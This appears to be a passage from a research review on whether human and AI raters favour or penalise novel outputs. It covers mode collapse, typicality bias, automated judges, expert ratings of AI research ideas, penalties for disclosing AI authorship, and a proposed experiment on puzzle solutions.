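Researchers could use HelpSteer to help separate aversion from caution if they split the matched pairs by how correct both answers were. When both answers are bad, cautious raters should lean towards the unusual one, but averse raters should not. Zhang and colleagues fitted a single weight to all the matched pairs, which would hide such a reversal.

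### Do raters cause the narrowing?

Trained models often repeat themselves, a problem known as mode collapse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examined stories by 20 models and found that names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from the same model's stories shared a name about 7% of the time. The paper lists typicality bias among the causes, but it also cites a study that traced one pattern, involving Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's training data. A model can learn such a pattern by imitating examples, even if no rater prefers it.

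Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, argue that imitation explains much of the narrowing. They had models of different sizes write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured how much features such as the location and the main character's name varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among the versions trained to follow instructions, larger models generally wrote less varied stories.

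The researchers also fine-tuned models on example answers. The more closely a model matched the examples, the less varied its stories were, and adding more examples reduced the variety further. They attribute this to the narrow range of subjects in the examples, which larger models are better at copying. This explanation doesn't require biased raters, although the people or models that wrote the examples may themselves have favored typical text.

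In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety three versions of Olmo 3, an open model, lost at each stage. They gave each version prompts from 15 tasks, including mathematics, summaries and stories, and compared the meanings of 16 answers to each prompt. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety.

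| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitating example answers. The Think version lost the most at that stage, and its examples came from only two other models. Preference training removed little variety from Think but a good deal more from Instruct, which had more left to lose. Instruct's 23% loss in preference training can't be attributed to human raters alone, because its preference data included pairs that a GPT model had judged.

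Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping because it came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the narrowing remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems, where the base model's answers had varied largely because many of them were wrong.

Further training does not always make answers less varied, either. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two answers from a model match and compared this with how often two people's answers match. Three of the four models repeated survey answers at 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. On programming problems, some models gave solutions that were too similar, and others gave solutions that were too varied. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought all four models close to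 the human level on both kinds of task.

This counts against the idea that narrowing is inevitable, but it doesn't refute typicality bias. In these experiments, the models learned to match the whole range of human answers. But developers who train on comparisons reward the answers that win, so collecting more comparisons doesn't remove a bias in them, as Skobelev and colleagues point out.

Zhang and colleagues describe a way to get more varied answers from a model without retraining it. A model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke each time, but it gives a wider range if the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. In creative writing, this method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. The result shows that trained models can still produce unusual answers. However, the method would be just as useful if narrow examples had caused the lack of variety,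 so we can learn little about raters from it.

### Expert and crowd preferences for novel text

Raters' expertise may affect whether they favour novelty. Saakyan and colleagues examined two existing sets of 450 comparisons. In the first, three expert writers chose between imitations of famous authors, one by a trained writer and one by a language model. In the second, members of the public chose between texts by two models on LMArena, a website where users vote on models' answers. The researchers had GPT-5 count the novel expressions in each text, adjusting for length.

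| Raters | Effect of novelty on the odds of being chosen | *p* value | Effect of expressions that don't suit the context | *p* value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | ×1.88 | 0.014 | ×0.95 | 0.83 |
| Crowd | ×1.24 | 0.054 | ×0.77 | 0.020 |

The experts more clearly favoured novelty, while the crowd more clearly favoured text without awkward expressions. This is roughly what ordinary judgement predicts, because people who know a field can trust their impression of an unusual sentence, while others may notice only that it is odd. It also agrees with the earlier finding that expertise helps people select novel ideas.

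However, the gap between experts and the crowd could be due to chance. Judging by the reported standard errors, a difference this large between the two novelty effects would arise about 14% of the time if the true effects were equal. The experts also saw one human text and one AI text in each pair, while the crowd saw only AI texts. Professional writers found expressions by people more creative than expressions by models, so the experts' novelty effect may partly reflect other things they liked about human writing. GPT-5 was also much worse at finding awkward expressions than novel ones, which makes the results in the last two columns less reliable.

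Even so, the crowd's choices leaned slightly towards novel text, so they give no evidence of a strong aversion to novelty. This doesn't contradict typicality bias, which Zhang and colleagues measured differently and mostly on answers that weren't fiction. A rater may enjoy a fresh image in a story and still want plain wording in an explanation of how to fix a bicycle.

### When a model does the judging

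Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. A model can't be nervous about a lottery or worry about its career, so if it prefers typical answers, there must be another reason, such as its training data.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of small open models through training. At each stage, the model wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories from the other family. Training made the stories more predictable. Their surprisal per token, measured with a base model from outside the family, fell by 7% to 9% in one family and about 24% in the other. Nearly all of this change came from training the models to imitate example answers.

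The models' judgements changed far less than their writing. When the researchers asked which story was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable story had grown by as much as one percentage point, though the data are consistent with an increase of up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. If typicality bias in the preference data had strongly affected these models, we might expect their judgements to shift as well as their writing. This is only weak evidence against the typicality account, because a model may not judge stories by the same standard it follows when writing them.

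When asked which story was "more creative", every trained judge failed a basic test that paired a story with the same words in random order. One chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Developers who rely on such a judge for creativity ratings could mistake its failure to interpret the question correctly for a bias against novelty.

Larger automated judges can favour typical images even when these are wrong. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested this with pairs of images. One prompt called for a pondside scene with an animal and a single small branch behind it. The correct image showed a cockroach and one branch, while the other showed a more typical animal, a cat, but got the branch wrong.

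| Judge | Correct image chosen: animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human raters | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |

Researchers trained the scoring models ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 on human feedback about images. Two of them did worse than guessing in every category, usually giving the wrong but typical image the higher score.

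The human raters did well even though the correct image was less typical. They only had to decide which image matched the prompt, so they could settle most doubts by counting branches. This result fits ordinary judgement and suggests that typicality influences people less when they can check an answer. It doesn't show which image they would have liked more, or how they would choose between two correct answers.

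The scoring models' errors also mean that a reward model's preference for typical answers may not come from its raters. Developers could check by having people and the reward model judge the same pairs of answers, each with one typical and one unusual answer of equal quality.

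## How experts judge unusual research ideas from AI

Someone comparing two images can count the branches, but a scientist usually can't tell whether a research proposal will work without doing the research. Researchers who judge proposals are therefore doing a kind of creative forecasting, much as circus performers do when they predict the success of other people's acts.

### Experts found AI ideas more novel

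In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked researchers to judge ideas from people and from a language model without knowing which were which. All the ideas were about better ways to word instructions to a model (prompting), because such projects take few resources to carry out.

Forty-nine researchers had ten days to write one idea each, for $300 and a chance of a $1,000 bonus. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, but only about 200 per topic were distinct. It then ranked its own ideas, and the top ones went to the reviewers. Si also picked a second set by hand. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style. In a small test, experts then did no better than guessing at telling AI ideas from human ones.

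Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. The human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, the model's top-ranked ideas 5.64 and the hand-picked ones 5.81. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

These reviewers did not seem to mark ideas down for being novel. Their overall scores correlated at 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility, almost the reverse of what Rietzschel found when students chose the "best" ideas for their own courses. Each reviewer gave all of an idea's scores, so one who liked an idea may have raised every score a little, but that should have raised the feasibility score too.

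The result doesn't mean that the model was more creative than the researchers. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that the model's ideas came from extensive sampling, while each person contributed one. The people's ideas were also not their best work, since 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

AI ideas don't always seem more novel than people's. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), online raters who didn't know the source of the ideas gave people's product ideas an average novelty rating of 40.6% and GPT-4's about 36%.

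An idea can also seem novel because the reviewer hasn't read the paper that already contains it. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which two experts were given the most relevant papers and classified 51 ideas by novelty, most of them AI-generated. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose only to 0.68 in a second round, which used a fixed definition of novelty and two categories instead of three.

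Si and colleagues' reviewers had to find any earlier papers themselves, and they agreed even less about which ideas were good. When the researchers used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with those choices 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At one AI conference, where reviewers read finished papers, agreement was 72%.

### Carrying out the ideas

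In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had researchers carry out 43 of these ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the model. Each researcher chose some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning its source. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours on the project, and wrote a four-page paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

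| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points. The only clear drop for the human ideas was 0.6 points, on the overall score. The drop was significantly larger for the AI ideas on all four measures.

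After the projects were carried out, the AI ideas scored lower on average than the human ones, but with only 43 projects these differences could be due to chance. The study therefore gives good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas compared with the human ones, but much weaker evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

Poor workmanship doesn't explain the fall. Reviewers gave both groups' code the same average score (3.58 out of 5) and found the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. The researchers did scale back six AI ideas that involved asking people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge a model's answers. They used automatic scoring instead, but leaving out all six ideas did not change the conclusions.

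This is the opposite of a novelty penalty, because the ideas that had seemed more novel got higher scores than their results justified. However, the study compared AI ideas with human ideas, not novel ideas with familiar ones, so reviewers may have overrated something else about the AI ideas, such as their ambitious plans. The AI ideas may also have been less novel than they seemed, since their novelty score fell by a point once reviewers could see the finished work. It would help to know whether scores also fell further for the most novel human ideas than for the other human ideas.

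Even within each group, the early scores predicted the later ones poorly. For expected effectiveness, the correlation between the scores before and after was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. With so few ideas, the true figure for the AI ideas could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. This still fits poorly with the circus study, where fellow creators were the best forecasters. One difference is that audiences reacted to the same videos the performers had watched, whereas an untested research idea may fail for reasons that aren't in the proposal.

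Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a 2024 model, so these scores are weak evidence about the quality of current models' ideas. They are more useful as evidence about the reviewers.

### How each view could explain the overrating

Ordinary judgement explains the result most easily. The reviewers' comments suggest that they scored ideas by how good they would be if they worked, which gives high scores even to ideas that probably won't. Before execution, they often assumed that the method would work, and wrote that the paper would be exciting if the experiments succeeded. Once there were results, almost all the reviewers took them into account. Caution doesn't explain the result, because it might lead a judge to overrate a poor unfamiliar idea but never to score it above average, and the AI ideas started well above the human ones.

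On the second view, it matters that the reviewers had no money to hand out and nobody to answer to if a project failed. Their review form, modelled on those of AI conferences, also asked about novelty and excitement. Like the editors at *Cell*, they may have been in a role that rewards spotting striking work. Reading a finished paper could then have made them think about "how". They complained about missing comparisons and high computing costs, which hardly anyone had mentioned earlier. In the 2014 experiments on student life, "how" thinking lowered the ratings of only the more creative ideas, so it could have lowered the ratings of the AI ideas more. But the reviewers had also learned how well the methods worked, and this alone could have lowered the scores.

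Supporters of the aversion view can explain this result only by adding an assumption. The view holds that novel ideas themselves raise doubt, and one reviewer called the outcome of an AI idea "pretty hard to predict". So it is not enough for supporters to point out that nobody made the reviewers feel uncertain, and that people in the comparison groups of the IAT experiments preferred creativity to practicality. They must also say that the doubt was too weak to trigger the aversion, or that the ideas' other attractions outweighed it. Either could be true, but without a measure of how uncertain the reviewers felt, the view would fit the results whether reviewers overrated or underrated the ideas.

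### How steady are scientists' ratings?

Experts can disagree with their own earlier judgments as well as with one another. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, participants rated six AI ideas based on their own publications and one idea from a recent paper in their field. The paper's idea was the same in both rounds, but nobody told participants it would reappear. They scored every idea for overall quality and on eight other scales, such as originality and clarity, which produced 7,938 ratings.

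Overall quality scores for the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01). There is stronger evidence that individual ratings are noisy. The changes between a participant's two scores had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and the reliability of the ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice. The weight that participants gave to originality, clarity and the other qualities did not change detectably.

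This noise affects both AI and human ideas, so it can't explain why AI ideas fell further, but it does suggest how cautious a judge should be. If these ratings are typical, the reliability of an impression (*k* in the formula for a cautious estimate) should be at most about 0.59, and lower if scientists make the same mistakes both times. A scientist whose first impression of an idea is 3 points above average should then expect it to be less than 2 points above average.

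The researchers also used the first round to tune an AI system that selected the ideas for the second. Ratings of the AI ideas rose by 0.29 points, but ratings of the unchanged idea rose by more. After subtracting each person's change on the unchanged idea, Zhang, Wang and Chen estimated that the AI ideas had got worse by 0.16 points. They conclude that the gain disappeared, but the confidence interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 is still possible. A safer conclusion is that comparisons of ratings from different times should include a repeated idea.

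### Does an AI label change the rating?

Si and colleagues hid the source of every idea, but outside experiments people often know or suspect that a model wrote something. If they rate it lower for that reason, the lower rating could easily be mistaken for a penalty for novelty. Researchers can isolate the effect of attributing a text to AI by showing everyone the same text and changing only the stated author, because the text is then equally novel in both groups.

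*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest test, which found a small penalty across 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 people. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, telling people that AI was involved lowered their evaluations by an average of 6.2%, and none of the attempts by Berg, who also ran the circus study, and his colleagues to reduce the penalty worked reliably. Readers found the writing less authentic, which is different from finding it too strange.

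*Know Your Author* (2026), a preregistered experiment with about 250 readers of short stories, found no reliable penalty for the AI label. Stories labelled as human averaged 4.72 and stories labelled as AI 4.52, while unlabelled stories scored lowest, at 4.37. This doesn't really contradict the larger study, because an experiment of this size would usually miss a difference of about 4%.

The label seems to matter less when people read for information:

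- *Explanatory texts.* In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 383 people who saw an AI label trusted the text slightly less than 391 who saw no source (5.21 against 5.38), a difference that could be due to chance.
- *News.* *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, a review of 47 studies, found that the effects on credibility mostly were absent or depended on the circumstances.
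- *Blogs about research.* Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026), in *Man vs. machine*, varied both the real author and the stated author for 366 readers in 11 countries. Readers rated AI-written blogs slightly lower, but saying that AI had written them offset most of the difference. The evidence for both effects is weak (*p* < 0.1).

In the closest test to expert review, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026, *LLM or Human?*) showed abstracts of scientific papers to 69 people with training in machine learning or related subjects. Those who had to guess the author did no better than chance. Telling people who the author was did not lower their trust in abstracts that a model had written (0.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 0.51 among those who were guessing). But it seemed to raise their trust in human abstracts, from 0.38 to 0.78, so a label may put AI work at a disadvantage without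 lowering its score.

Labels can also change how novel a work seems, which makes the effect of the label harder to separate from the effect of novelty. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less novel when they were labeled as AI-made. But *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review, describes a study in which people found work less authentic but more original when told that AI was more involved. Experimenters studying novelty should hide the source, or assign labels at random to both unusual and ordinary work.

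### When a computer can check the answer

Some AI outputs can be judged without relying on anyone's taste. Si and colleagues mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that developed efficient new ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. A computer can check the algebra to confirm that such a method always gives the right answer, then count the steps it needs.

An expert who saw only a description of the method might doubt it because it looked strange. Any of the three views could explain that reaction, as could the typicality bias found in people who rate model answers. Mathematicians can address similar doubts about a proof by writing it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An expert may still find a checked result ugly or surprising, but that is no longer a reason to doubt it.

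People still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean means what mathematicians think it means, and judge whether the result is interesting. Lean also can't help anyone decide, before there is a proof, whether an approach is worth trying.

Most outputs have no comparable check. Tests can catch errors in a program, but only in the cases someone thought to test. We can check an idea for an experiment by running it, which took about 100 hours for each of the simple projects above and could take years in medicine. We can't judge a new product until customers have tried it. Readers' reactions may be the only check on a story, and with policy advice, we may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

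Bao and Evans (2026) obtained 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. Each scientist rated ideas that AI had generated from the scientist's own papers for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Averaging this many ratings removes most individual noise, but it does not remove any mistakes that the scientists share.

AI reviewers may just have different preferences from the scientists they replace. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave human-written proposals an average of 3.52 out of 5, within the range for the different AI authors (3.25 to 3.74). Claude Opus 4.8 gave the human proposals 3.59 and the AI ones 4.47, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 showed a similar gap. We can't tell from the scores which reviewers were right.

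AI reviewers can be sensitive to labels too. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested them on papers that were identical except for a statement about the use of AI. The reviewers did not penalise papers that disclosed only AI assistance, but they marked down papers that were described as the work of an AI agent.

### Testing raters on problems with known answers

Problems with checkable answers would also make it easier to test the three views, because researchers could know which solutions are right without asking the raters. An experiment could use mathematical puzzles that take about ten minutes, each with four written solutions:

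| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary method** | one solution | one solution |
| **Unusual method** | one solution | one solution |

The researchers would first give the puzzles to a separate group and count a method as unusual if hardly anyone used it. They would match the solutions for length and clarity, and hide whether a person or a model had written them.

Half the raters, chosen at random, would try to solve each puzzle before seeing any solutions. The other half would write criteria for a good solution, as the "managers" did in Berg's laboratory experiment. Each rater would then see one of the four solutions to each puzzle and estimate the chance that it was correct, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers would tell everyone that half of the solutions using ordinary methods were correct, and so were half of those using unusual methods, so that raters would have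 no reason to expect unusual methods to fail more often.

The next table uses invented percentages to show the kind of pattern each view predicts. Each percentage is the average estimate for solutions that use an unusual method. In this example, all raters give correct solutions by ordinary methods 80% and incorrect ones 30%.

| View | Preparation | Unusual and correct | Unusual and incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
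| Aversion | either | 65% | 15% |
| Mindset and role | tried the puzzle | 80% | 30% |
| Mindset and role | wrote criteria | 65% | 15% |
| Ordinary judgement | tried the puzzle | 75% | 35% |
| Ordinary judgement | wrote criteria | 65% | 45% |

As with good and poor novel ideas, dislike lowers both estimates, while caution moves them closer together. Caution leaves their average at 55%, the same as for ordinary methods. All three views predict that raters who wrote criteria will give correct solutions an estimate of 65%.

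Trying the puzzle could help by changing a rater's mindset, which should raise both estimates for unusual methods, or by teaching the rater about the problem, which should push the estimates further apart. A third group could read a short explanation of the puzzle without attempting it. If this group did as well as the people who tried the puzzle, knowledge would be the more likely reason.

Trying the puzzle could also backfire. Someone who has just found the ordinary solution may be attached to it, as circus performers were to their own acts. The researchers could check this by comparing raters who used the ordinary method with raters who made no progress.

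The aversion view also predicts that the penalty will grow when people feel uncertain. To test this, the researchers could add the earlier comparison between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $10 within each group. If the lottery lowered estimates for both correct and incorrect unusual solutions, but not for ordinary ones, the other two views would not easily explain the result.

Because a correct solution to a puzzle isn't necessarily valuable, researchers could repeat the experiment with research ideas that someone has already carried out. Si and colleagues have released their data, so new reviewers could forecast the results of the same 43 projects after either sketching their own idea on the topic or writing criteria for a good one. The researchers would have to exclude anyone who had read the resulting papers. Forty-three ideas are also too few to provide many examples of each combination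 of unusual or ordinary and successful or unsuccessful.
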